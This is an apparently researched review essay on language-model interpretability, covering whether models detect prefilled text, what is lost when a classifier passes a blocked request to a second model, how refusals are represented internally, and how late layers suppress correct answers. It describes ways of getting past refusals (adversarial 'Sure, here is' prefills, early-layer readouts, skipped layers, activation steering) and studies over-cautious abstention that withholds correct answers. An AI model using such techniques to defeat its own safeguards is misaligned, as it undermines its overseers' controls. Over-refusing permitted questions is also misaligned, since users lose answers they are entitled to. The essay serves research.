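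In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models use that information. The prompt asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting. Lindsey prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically answered that it was an accident.

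A model could reach this verdict by working out from scratch what response the sentence would have prompted, or by using the prediction it had formed before the prefill. Lindsey tested whether the earlier activations mattered by changing them. To get a vector for "bread", he took the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then added this vector at the tokens of the original sentence, before the prefill, and asked the same question.

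With the vector in place, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intentional. In one example, it also made up a reason why "bread" had come to mind. Lindsey measured how often the model disowned the word across 50 random pairs of sentence and word, at several layers and five injection strengths, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging the answers. The rate fell within a range of layers, with the largest effect slightly past the middle of the network. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest falls, though many other Claude models showed smaller ones. (The success rate of about 20% that Lindsey reports for Opus 4.1 comes from a separate test, in which the model had to detect and name an injected concept.)

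The controls rule out some simpler explanations:

- Adding the vector for a random other word tested whether any disturbance would make the model accept the prefill. The effect depended on the vector matching the prefilled word.
- Adding the matching vector to the later question, after the prefill, didn't have a similar effect. The concept had to be present at the earlier positions.
- Asking the model to repeat the sentence checked that the injection hadn't simply overwritten the words on the page.

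The verdict therefore depends partly on the content of activations at earlier positions. This is good evidence that a prefill doesn't erase these activations and that the model can use them later. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word in the answer, represented by the query, with the word the model expected, represented by the key, but he didn't identify such heads in this experiment.

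The result is weaker evidence that the model was consulting a stored intention. An injected "bread" vector may make the sentence seem partly about bread, in which case a model that recomputed which word the sentence suggested would also be more likely to arrive at "bread". The repetition test doesn't rule this out, because a model can copy a sentence accurately and still represent its meaning differently. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between recomputing from the raw input and reading a finished prediction. The experiment also didn't measure which word the model would have said without the prefill, so it doesn't show what answer, if any, the prefill overrode.

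### Swapping the cached question

G. and Lindsey used activations that the model had computed itself instead of artificial vectors. They wrote eight pairs of prompts with matching token counts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting"), and the other named it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). They told Llama-3.1-70B to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer.

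In five of the eight topics, the model usually detected a short prefill and reported it, as with "Haggis is" after "Think of a food". The probability that it did so ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across the five topics. When the researchers replaced the cached keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the specific prompt, the probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

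The swap also worked in reverse. When the model had chosen its own food, replacing the cached question with "Describe haggis" could make it report a prefill that hadn't happened. The researchers induced this error in all eight topics, though when they had to make the swap varied. The swap could work even after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. The activations of the answer were unchanged by then, so the model was evidently comparing the answer with the cached question at the last moment.

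But the swap replaces everything the later passes can read from the user's tokens, including the words themselves, so for those passes it amounts to changing the question. An answer about haggis fits "Describe haggis" whether or not the model stored a plan to discuss it. A more selective experiment would swap only the keys and values from later layers, where a planned topic is more likely to be. Researchers could also use two open-ended questions that lead the model to different foods.

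Some independent evidence suggests the model had already selected a topic. Across 50 samples of each open-ended prompt, the instruct model concentrated on far fewer topics than the base model. An off-topic prefill also affected the rest of the answer. G. and Lindsey placed the same prefill after the specific and the open-ended prompt and measured entropy from the 6th to the 300th token. In the instruct model, entropy was higher after the open-ended prompt in every domain. The pattern reversed in the base model, as we might expect if the prefill simply narrowed an open question.

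"Intention" has a limited meaning here, because the activations at the user's tokens depend only on the text up to that point. They can encode a strong preference for pizza over haggis, but they can't encode the result of a random draw that the program makes later. A prefill therefore overrides a tendency to give some answer, and that tendency may be much weaker than a settled choice.

The internal measure of surprise from the earlier experiment doesn't explain the model's explicit verdict. The researchers split the effect of the cache swap into a part inside the subspace for entropy and surprise and a part outside it. Adding only the part inside left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the part outside reproduced the full effect. So a foreign token can make later predictions less certain through one mechanism, while a separate mechanism determines whether the model reports the token.

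### How often models recognise a prefill

Lindsey co-authored both experiments, so the second doesn't independently replicate the first. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) put his question to ten open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used 1,085 harmful requests and prefilled the answers with openings meant to make the model comply, such as "Sure, here is". Their main analysis covers the requests where the prefill changed whether the model refused. On average, the models described 25.3% of these answers as intended.

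A low claim rate could just mean that a model disowns everything, so Nguyen and colleagues also asked about ordinary answers and took the difference:

Δ = P(claim | no prefill) − P(claim | prefill)

Qwen3-14B claimed about 87% of its ordinary answers and 13% of the prefilled ones, the largest gap at 74.1 percentage points. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps, so they showed little ability to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

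This confirms that some open models can answer Lindsey's question better than chance, but they may use a different mechanism. When the models disowned an answer, they mostly cited safety or said that they should have refused. Nguyen and colleagues edited the weights of six models so that the models could no longer write along the direction associated with refusal, and the gap fell to nearly zero. A model might therefore judge that the text is harmful and conclude that it couldn't have meant it, without consulting its earlier activations. Removing a random direction also reduced the gap in most cases, so the judgement doesn't depend only on the refusal direction.

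A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. When Nguyen and colleagues asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?", three of the Qwen models almost always said no, whether or not the response had been prefilled. A model can call a prefilled answer an accident and also deny that anyone tampered with it, so its report is hard to treat as a reliable account of what happened.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the influence of harmful content by asking models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered consistently across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's written reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether any of the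 text had come from someone else.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text. These detection rates are a lower bound on what the model can do, because the researchers didn't let it reason before answering. With the strongest prompting they tried, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

The model also returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of the cases with tampered reasoning, often without reporting that the text was foreign. With a false earlier turn inserted, the model returned to its usual choice without detecting the insertion in 28% of responses, and detected it but followed it anyway in 4%. For a prefill at the start of the answer, the figures were 12% and 28%. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

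An override at the start of an answer can therefore be temporary, since the model may return to its usual answer after the forced words. We can't tell from these results whether it gets that answer from cached activations or by answering the question again, because the original question is still in the text.

Superficial cues also influence the verdict. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. In one set of longer transcripts, the testing software inserted hidden formatting tags. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason for its verdict, and removing them substantially changed the results. A model may therefore be able to report a prefill correctly without access to its earlier intentions.

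Two other papers raise problems for the injection method, although neither repeats the prefill experiment. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Strong injections in early layers produced up to 97.3% accuracy. But the same injections caused an almost equal shift towards "yes" on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 across all conditions, so the apparent detection was just a general shift towards "yes".

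Lindsey's prefill experiment is better protected against this problem, because a general shift towards "I meant it" should also occur with the vector for an unrelated word. He also tested the unrelated yes-or-no questions on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in affirmative answers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injected-thought test in large open models and found that models can detect that something unusual happened even when they can't reliably identify it. The models' guesses favour common, concrete words. If the same is true of prefills, a model could correctly report that "bread" was unintended but fail to identify what it would have written instead, so asking it afterwards would be a poor way to recover an overridden answer.

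### Passing a blocked request to another model

After a prefill, the same network can still access its earlier activations, but in a fallback another network takes over and can't access them. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, developers can choose to have a second Claude model answer when a safety classifier declines a request. What the second model receives depends on when the classifier acts and whether the system is streaming the answer to the user.

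| When the classifier acts | What the second model reads | What it doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | The request | Any activations that the first model computed from the request |
| Partway through, with streaming | The request and the partial text of the answer | The first model's activations, written reasoning and tool calls from the unfinished answer |
| Partway through, without streaming | The request | All of the above and the partial text |

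Suppose the classifier stops an answer after sixty tokens of text. With streaming, the user has already seen those tokens, and the second model continues from them. Without streaming, the API drops them and the second model starts the answer over. The first model did the same work in both cases, but its text influences the new answer only with streaming.

The loss of activations is inferred from how the networks work. The first model computes its keys and values with its own weights, and a model with different weights generally can't use them, so the second model has to process the request itself and build a new cache. Anthropic's billing rules fit this account, because a developer who retries a request manually pays the full cost of writing the second model's prompt cache unless a credit refunds it.

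Suppose that by the sixtieth token, the first model had represented "Paris" as the answer it was about to give but hadn't written it yet. With streaming, the second model reads those sixty tokens and may also arrive at "Paris", but it has to compute the answer itself. The first model's written reasoning doesn't carry over either, because the API passes only the text of the answer.

The partial answer is effectively a prefill from another model for the second model. G. and Lindsey found that each of five instruct models was less certain when it read another model's answers than when it read its own. In the largest models they compared, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token. If this also holds for Claude models, the second model may continue less confidently than it would from its own opening. But the experiment compared different model families, and two Claude models may write more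 alike.

Fallback can also affect later questions in the same conversation. For about an hour afterward, Anthropic's API tries to send further requests that allow fallback straight to the second model, to avoid paying for another attempt that the classifier would probably decline. The first model usually doesn't run on those requests, so it computes no answer for a filter to override.

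## What remains inside a model when it refuses

Unlike an answer blocked by a text classifier, a learned refusal leaves no withheld text, so researchers have to infer from the activations what the network computed. A refusing model might represent that the request is harmful, that it is about to refuse, or what the answer is.

Evidence that a model recognised a request as dangerous, or that it refused, isn't evidence that it had computed an answer. A model could recognise a request for a poison recipe as dangerous without knowing any recipes, and it could refuse a harmless question because of one alarming word. Testing whether filters override useful content requires evidence of the answer itself, but many experiments on refusal measure something else.

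### Recognising harm and preparing to refuse

Models with safety training mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so harm and refusal are hard to tell apart in ordinary cases. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

They compared the position of the last token in the user's request with that of the last marker token, one of a few that chat software adds after the request to show that it is the model's turn. The network predicts the first token of its response at that last marker.

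In three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests (μ_RH) and for answered harmless requests (μ_AH) at each layer. They then scored the exceptions by

s(h) = cos(h, μ_RH) − cos(h, μ_AH)

A positive score means that the activation h is closer to those of refused harmful requests. The average scores had opposite signs at the two positions:

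| Exception | At the last token of the request | At the last marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, the activations mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, regardless of what the model did next. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that tend to trigger refusals, so the scores probably reflect more than alarming words.

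The result at the last marker is less surprising, since the activation there determines whether the response opens with a refusal. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, however, the pattern appeared in early layers, well before the network produces a token, while in Llama 2 it appeared only in later layers.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two representations have different effects. They took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". The researchers defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Steering along this direction could change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction still tended to produce "No".

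The two directions clearly do different things. But "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the second result doesn't show that the model still considered the request harmless.

### When recognition doesn't lead to refusal

Li and Harris (2026) found a similar gap in *SafeDepth* between the layers that recognise harm and those that produce a refusal. They studied FlexiDepth, a modified version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that saves computation by skipping some of the upper 16 of its 32 layers for some tokens. The ordinary model gave harmful responses to 8.3% of a set of disguised harmful requests, and FlexiDepth did so for 41.7%.

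To test whether the model's activations still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, the researchers trained a linear probe at each layer on the activation of the last prompt token. At layer 16, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.946 on new prompts, meaning it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 95% of the time. FlexiDepth can skip only layers above layer 16, so skipping couldn't have affected the activations this probe used.

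Recognition often didn't lead to refusal. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still scored as dangerous at layer 20 but received a harmful answer. But Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last prompt token reflect refusal more than harm, so the probe may have detected a developing refusal that later layers reversed. Either way, a danger signal in the middle of the network doesn't determine the response.

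Li and Harris then switched a single later layer on or off while the model processed the prompt. In six combinations of prompt and layer, skipping the layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In one, running a layer that had been skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change, so a single layer can reverse the outcome but rarely does. Some of this stability could come from self-repair, in which other layers compensate for the change, or several layers may each contribute enough to produce a refusal.

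Running all the skipped layers while the model processed the prompt, but not while it wrote the response, reduced harmful responses from 41.7% to 9.6%. Running them only while it wrote the response reduced harmful responses to 36.4%. So the upper layers seem to do most of the computation needed for refusal by the time the model chooses its first token. Some of the improvement came from a general reluctance to answer, since running the layers only on the prompt also raised refusals on XSTest from 12.0% to 27.6%.

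In another example, the researchers took the layer-16 activation at the last token of a request to exploit security flaws and copied it into a run where the user had asked how to repair them. The model began by saying that it couldn't provide tutorials, then offered an outline for repairing the flaws. A random replacement of the same size didn't produce the refusal-like opening. The copied activation made the model sound reluctant but didn't change the task. The model could still attend to the repair request at earlier positions, which probably explains why the rest of the answer stayed on topic.

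These experiments can support the claim that a model recognised a request as harmful and answered it anyway. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) point out in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* that this claim needs a measure of harm recognition that is independent of the model's behaviour. The claim that a model knew the answer and refused anyway likewise needs an independent measure of whether it knew the answer, which a harm probe can't provide.

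### One direction or a distributed process

According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier work found that a single direction in the residual stream can control whether a chat model refuses. This finding does not show where or when the network computes the refusal.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* that refusal happens in stages, at a small number of layers and token positions. They wrote 40 pairs of prompts that differ in a harmful word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They copied the residual stream from the harmful run into the harmless one, at one token position and three neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded where this was enough to make the model refuse.

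Copying the activations at the harmful word itself often worked, even in early layers. The strongest effect came from the tokens immediately after it, in the middle layers. It then weakened and partly recovered at the last token of the prompt. At later tokens, the patches that worked were in deeper layers. (In some cases the patched model began with "I'm", as in "I'm sorry", but continued with "happy". Counting only the first token would have overstated the number of refusals.)

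The method shows where a copied activation is enough to cause a refusal in a harmless run, but not whether the refusal in the harmful run depends on that activation. It is also unclear what the activation represents. In the bomb example, the token after the harmful word is the question mark, which is also the last token of the request. Hu and colleagues call this position the onset of refusal, but Zhao and colleagues found that activations there mainly reflect harmfulness, so the two papers may be describing the same activations. Steering along the harmfulness direction also makes models refuse, so the patch may transfer a representation of harmfulness that later layers turn into a refusal.

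The single-direction result is compatible with a distributed process, because components at many positions could contribute to a signal that varies along one direction by the end of the prompt. Changing the activations along that direction would then control the refusal without revealing how the network had computed it. Hu and colleagues accept that fixed directions work for steering, but they object to relying on the final position, or on an average over the prompt, to detect harmful requests.

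The evidence that models have several directions is stronger for the reasons behind a refusal than for the refusal itself. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differed between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more alike. A model could have several ways of recognising danger that all lead to much the same refusal.

The order of events matters more for the override hypothesis than the number of directions. If the network starts preparing a refusal right after the harmful word, it may do so before computing any of the answer. This would resemble the choice between prompt and memory that Minder and colleagues found in Llama, where the model seemed to select a source before most of the answer arrived. But the network could also be retrieving facts about the subject in the same layers, and none of these experiments tested for this.

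### Whether the decoder supplied the answer

In an older paper, *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did look for content. They started with harmful requests that two open models had refused, 169 for Llama 2 13B and 157 for Vicuna 13B. They used a form of Patchscopes to generate responses whose first token came from one of the first five layers instead of the last. Three people rated each response as safe, harmful or uninformative.

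Both models, especially Vicuna, gave harmful responses more often this way than normally. They also gave more uninformative responses. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that harmful information is present in the early layers and that safeguards act in later ones. If that information includes the answer, this result comes close to directly demonstrating the override hypothesis.

However, they describe the shortcut only for the first token, so the complete network probably generated the rest. Each later pass continues a response that doesn't open with a refusal, and can compute the answer as it goes. The decoder in this experiment would then be the model itself, running normally on an altered opening. The harmful content would show that the weights can produce such an answer, but not that the first five layers contained it when the model refused.

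The choice of layers makes this more likely. Llama 2 13B has 40 layers, and after five the network has done little of its processing. In Gurnee and colleagues' work on Claude models, the Jacobian lens showed mostly noise in about the first third of the network. An early layer could easily produce a first token that isn't a refusal without working out anything that follows.

The ratings are also fairly noisy. Agreement between raters was 0.324 on Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes the size of the increase in harmful responses uncertain, but it doesn't explain why they increased.

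Questions with one-token answers would avoid the main problem, because if a readout of a middle layer gave "Paris" as the first token, no later forward pass could have supplied it.

### Correct answers lost to a cautious instruction

Harmless questions with known answers make it easier to measure what is lost when a model refuses. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) used such questions to test three open vision-language models, which take an image and text as input. They sampled 2,000 image-question pairs from each of three benchmarks. VQA-v2 has open-ended questions about photographs, GQA has questions about how objects relate to each other, and POPE has questions about whether an object is in the image.

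Each model answered every question twice. The first prompt asked only for a concise answer. The second described the model as safe and cautious and told it to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible. This filter combines a prompt changed at run time with whatever tendency to decline the model has learned, so the results may not apply to refusals of dangerous requests.

Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-v1.6 never abstained, and Phi-3-Vision abstained on 4–7% of questions. Under the cautious prompt, Qwen3-VL abstained on 28–56%, Phi-3-Vision on 36–44% and LLaVA on 3–13%. The images and questions were the same, so the models could have given an answer. That answer might have been wrong, however, because Gupta and Chakraborty's comparison includes wrong answers.

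Their experiment with activation edits gives a better indication. They calculated the difference between a model's average activations on questions it abstained from and on questions it answered, then subtracted this difference from the model's activations while it ran with the cautious prompt. The table shows the results before and after the edit for the two models that abstained most.

| Model | Benchmark | Abstained | Correct | Wrong |
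|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | VQA-v2 | 32% → 9% | 63% → 81% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-VL | GQA | 28% → 5% | 53% → 63% | 19% → 32% |
| Qwen3-VL | POPE | 56% → 1% | 41% → 68% | 3% → 33% |
| Phi-3-Vision | VQA-v2 | 44% → 33% | 34% → 39% | 22% → 28% |
| Phi-3-Vision | GQA | 40% → 30% | 33% → 45% | 27% → 25% |
| Phi-3-Vision | POPE | 36% → 10% | 55% → 85% | 9% → 5% |

The first row shows the clearest loss. The edit recovered correct answers to a net 18 of every 100 questions and added 5 wrong ones. If it did not change the other answers, about 78% of the recovered answers were right. That is lower than the 93% accuracy on the questions Qwen3-VL had answered before the edit, but the cautious prompt had still kept useful answers from the user.

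The results in the other rows for Qwen3-VL are weaker. By the same calculation, 43% of the recovered answers on GQA were right, compared with 74% of the answers the model gave without the edit. On POPE, which uses yes-or-no questions, about 47% were right, no better than guessing. (The paper's POPE figures for the edited model add up to 102%.) The cautious prompt seems to have worked partly as intended there, by making the model decline questions it was likely to get wrong.

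The POPE figures have another problem. In one example, Qwen3-VL was asked whether there is a car in the image. It answered "No" under the ordinary prompt and "Not visible" under the cautious one. Gupta and Chakraborty counted any response containing "not visible" as an abstention, but here it means no. Some of the 56% counted as abstentions were therefore probably answers.

In Phi-3-Vision, correct answers on GQA and POPE rose by more than abstentions fell, so the edit must have corrected some wrong answers as well as releasing withheld ones. Testing random edits of the same size would help show whether the effect depends on the chosen direction. In the sycophancy experiments by Wang and colleagues, adding random directions during training sometimes improved refusal as much as adding the direction they were studying.

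### Whether the visual answer had formed

The lost answers in the first row could still have arisen in two ways. Qwen3-VL may have worked out the answer and then declined to give it, or the cautious prompt may have prevented the work and the edit restarted it. Gupta and Chakraborty favour the first explanation, and they support it by measuring how much the image influences the output at each layer:

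Vₗ = zₗ(original image) − zₗ(blurred image)

Here z is the logit of the first token the model generated from the original image. The influence remained when the models abstained. Gupta and Chakraborty take this as evidence that the answer was still available to the models.

However, when a model abstains with "Not visible", V measures how much the image affects the logit of "Not". The image might affect that logit because the model judges it too unclear, without representing the street or zoo it would otherwise have named. The image's influence also weakened in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL and LLaVA during abstentions. A more direct measurement would track the logit of "street" through the run that ends in "Not visible" and compare it with the logits of unrelated tokens. This would also help distinguish suppression from redirection.

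They also considered whether the models abstained because they were uncertain. Under both prompts, the entropy of the next-token distribution and the gap between its two highest logits were similar for the questions the models answered and the questions they abstained on. The relevant comparison is under the ordinary prompt, where the model was choosing an answer in both cases, and it counts against uncertainty as the whole explanation. But the low accuracy of the recovered answers on GQA and POPE suggests that the questions the models abstained on were harder, and a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

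The best evidence that the model had already formed answers when it abstained is that editing a late layer reduced abstentions much more than editing an early one. Many of the answers are only a word or two long, so the first token often contains most of the answer. If an edit near the end of the network changes that token from "Not" to the correct answer, few layers remain in which the network could have worked out the answer from the image. The information was probably present before the edit, at least for some questions. Confirming this would require checking the recovered first tokens individually, because the published accuracy covers complete responses, and the model runs through all its layers again to produce each later token.

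The models also represented the decision to abstain differently. In Qwen3-VL, the activations for answered and abstained questions separated along the direction from the middle layers onward, while in Phi-3-Vision they largely overlapped. The edit also reduced abstentions less in Phi-3-Vision. A direction that works well in one model may capture only part of the process in another.

### Reasoning that the model never writes

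A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it responds, so it can refuse at more points. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) distinguishes decisions made before the reasoning begins, during it, and between the reasoning and the response. If the model refuses after writing out a solution, the solution is visible in the text, and it is reasonable to describe the refusal as redirection. A model that refuses before it starts reasoning may never do most of the work.

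Some models do skip the reasoning on politically sensitive prompts, as Cyberey and Evans found in *Steering the CensorShip* (2025). They tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 1,455 prompts that the Chinese government would probably find objectionable, 513 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The models rarely skipped the reasoning on the harmful and harmless prompts. On the sensitive prompts, more than 44% of the responses skipped it but contained no refusal phrase, so a search for refusals alone would have missed them.

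*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 responses from DeepSeek-R1-70B, half of them refusals. The reasoning was empty in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. This implies that about 96 of the 150 other responses also had empty reasoning. The other responses included short harmless answers and longer ones that followed official Chinese positions.

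To test whether the missing reasoning causes the refusals, researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions that it normally answers. It refused only three, including a question about types of tea. Judging by the logits, skipping the reasoning raised the chance of a refusal somewhat, but seldom enough to cause one. More likely, something in the prompt leads the model both to skip the reasoning and to refuse.

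When a question takes several written steps to answer and a model refuses without writing them, it does not compute the answer. Its weights may still hold the relevant knowledge. Rager and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 has detailed knowledge of topics it refuses to discuss.

Factual questions are less clear-cut because a model can recall some facts, such as the capital of France, without written reasoning. The same may be true of what happened at a famous protest. The model could represent part of the answer while it processes the question, then write an empty block of reasoning and refuse. Probing the last token of the question, with the controls for the prompt's own wording, would help show whether the model has represented part of the answer by then.

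## Correct answers lost and recovered in the late layers

Researchers can also test the override hypothesis without refusals, using harmless questions with known answers. They can track support for the correct answer across the layers and check whether the late layers lower it, as the hypothesis predicts, or raise it.

### Letters that models miscount

Datta and colleagues gave open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The models did little better. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to most prompts regardless of the word, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three counts.

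The activations held more information than these answers suggest. Linear probes at the last token of the word recovered the number of letters in held-out words with over 80% accuracy in most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, so some of the information seems not to reach that position.

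Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it. The probe results don't fully support this, because each probe was trained for one letter. The probe for "p" could recover the number of p's from the word's spelling even if the network had never identified "p" as the letter in question. A useful control would apply the same probe to prompts that ask about a different letter. If it recovered the number of p's equally well, the activations would contain the word's spelling but not necessarily an answer.

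Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers from each of two models to see what happens late in the network. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each component widened the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the correct one.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 | Negligible |
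| Attention heads in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

This measure can't record a late correction, because when a model is right, its answer and the right answer are the same token and the gap is zero. When a model is wrong, the gap has to end above zero. If no count had much probability in the middle layers, the gap must open late, regardless of what those layers had computed.

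Qwen's tendency to answer "1" suggests a simpler explanation, a constant late-layer bias of the kind that can make logit lens results misleading. If the late layers pushed towards "1" on every prompt, they would seem to override the right answer when the count is 2 or 3 and to support it when the count is 1.

Datta and colleagues didn't remove any of these components, so we don't know whether the right counts would come back. They did copy activations between an original prompt and an altered one with a different count. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying the output of one last-layer attention head from the original prompt into the altered one moved the model away from the original count, by 10–15% of the difference between the two runs. The model already favoured the right count on the prompts they chose, so this head works against the right answer even then. *The Hydra Effect* found that late MLPs tend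 to lower the score of whichever token is leading, and this head may do something similar.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) intervenes more directly, on factual questions where a readout can decode the right answer but the model doesn't give it. In most models, raising the right answer's support to a calibrated level corrected most of the failures. In some of the others, the wrong answer still ranked higher, which is closer to redirection. The paper also corrects its earlier version, which sorted whole models into types based on a distorted readout. But any token will win if an experimenter raises its logit far enough, so these results show how far the right answer fell short, not what had lowered it.

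Vision-language models may lose answers in a similar way. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) tests them on images that contradict the accompanying text. Intermediate layers often predict the correct answer from the image, but later layers shift towards the text. Changing the decoding procedure recovers correct answers without retraining. The text is always misleading in these tests, so any late shift towards it counts as a loss, but the same shift would help if the text were right and the image unclear.

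### Forbidding the right answer

Telling a model not to say a particular word gives researchers more control, because they can compare the same question with and without the instruction. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama 2 chat models to answer truthfully in one word but never to say a forbidden word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word was either the right answer, "California", or another word, such as "Florida" or "floor". Forbidding the right answer cut the 7-billion-parameter model's odds of giving it more than a thousandfold on average.

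That average covers only facts selected for a strong effect. Wang and colleagues kept a fact only if the model answered correctly more than half the time when another word was forbidden, and forbidding the right answer cut its odds at least a hundredfold. This selection is reasonable for studying how suppression works, but it means the thousandfold figure doesn't measure how reliably Llama 2 obeys such instructions.

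They split the final residual stream into 1,057 components: the original token vector, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. To score component i, they took a run in which another word was forbidden and replaced only that component's contribution to the final sum:

importance(i) = E[ LO(h − rᵢ + r′ᵢ) − LO(h) ]

Here h is the final residual stream, rᵢ is the component's contribution to it, and r′ᵢ is its contribution when the right answer is forbidden. LO is the log-odds of the right answer, log(p / (1 − p)). The more negative the score, the more the component helps suppress the answer. Like path patching, the score leaves out self-repair.

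Replacing the top 35 components together, 28 attention heads and 7 MLPs, suppressed the right answer as much as replacing all 1,057. The equivalent number was 36 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The suppression is therefore spread over many components, but they are a small part of the network. The components work in different ways. The most important head, in layer 18 of 32, gives 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, whereas another of the top 12 gives it 0.04%.

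Many of the top heads lower the logit of whatever word they attend to. They also attend more to the forbidden word when it is the right answer than when it isn't. This suggests that the last position already contains some information about the answer before these heads act, although information about what kind of word would fit might also explain the difference in attention.

The replacement answers are good evidence of suppression. When Wang and colleagues forbade the right answer, the model usually gave the next-ranked answer that was not a near-synonym and did not begin the same way. If the top candidates were normally "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", in that order, the model would output "Tennis". We would expect this if the heads lowered the logits of the right answer and its close relatives and left the others much as they were. If the heads instead redirected the model towards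 a particular substitute, there would be no reason to expect the runner-up.

The same heads can suppress a right answer that nobody has forbidden. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the 7-billion-parameter model answered the bridge question with "California" 96.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues then described the model in its instructions as an assistant "from California". The probability of "California" fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. They recovered the right answer in steps by restoring components to their outputs from the original run:

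- restoring the top suppressing head raised "California" to 37.3%;
- restoring the top three heads raised it to 59.9%;
- restoring four MLPs as well raised it to 94.3%.

This is close to what the override hypothesis describes, since identifiable components lower the score of a useful answer, and the answer recovers when their contributions change. But the restored outputs came from a run that answered "California", so some of the recovery may have come from outputs that raised the word's score. The MLPs in particular may have raised it as well as no longer lowering it. The trick also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues found no version that worked on the largest model, though they didn't examine its heads in the same detail.

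### Where the instruction takes effect

*Forbidden Facts* leaves out the prompts on which the instruction had little effect. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one-word answers, such as "The capital of France is", told it not to use the expected word, and compared the cases where it succeeded with those where it failed. The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27.

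Whether the instruction worked depended partly on P₀, the probability that the model would give the word without it. Over 40,000 sampled answers, the chance that the forbidden word appeared was roughly

P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

where σ is the logistic function. The word appeared in 5% of answers when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8.

Rana then used the logit lens to compare prompts in that upper range. Until layer 22, the forbidden word's first token had almost no probability in any condition. Without the instruction, its probability then rose to 0.94 on prompts where the instruction would fail and 0.93 on prompts where the instruction would succeed. With the instruction, the probability rose to 0.86 when the instruction failed. When the instruction succeeded, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22, as we would expect if the answer formed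 and later layers suppressed it.

Direct logit attribution shows which parts of the last layer differ between successes and failures. The MLP in layer 27 added 9.7 to the forbidden word's logit in successes and 12.4 in failures. Attention in the same layer subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Most of the difference therefore comes from how strongly the MLP promotes the word. These figures cover only the forbidden word, so the MLP may also be raising the logits of other words.

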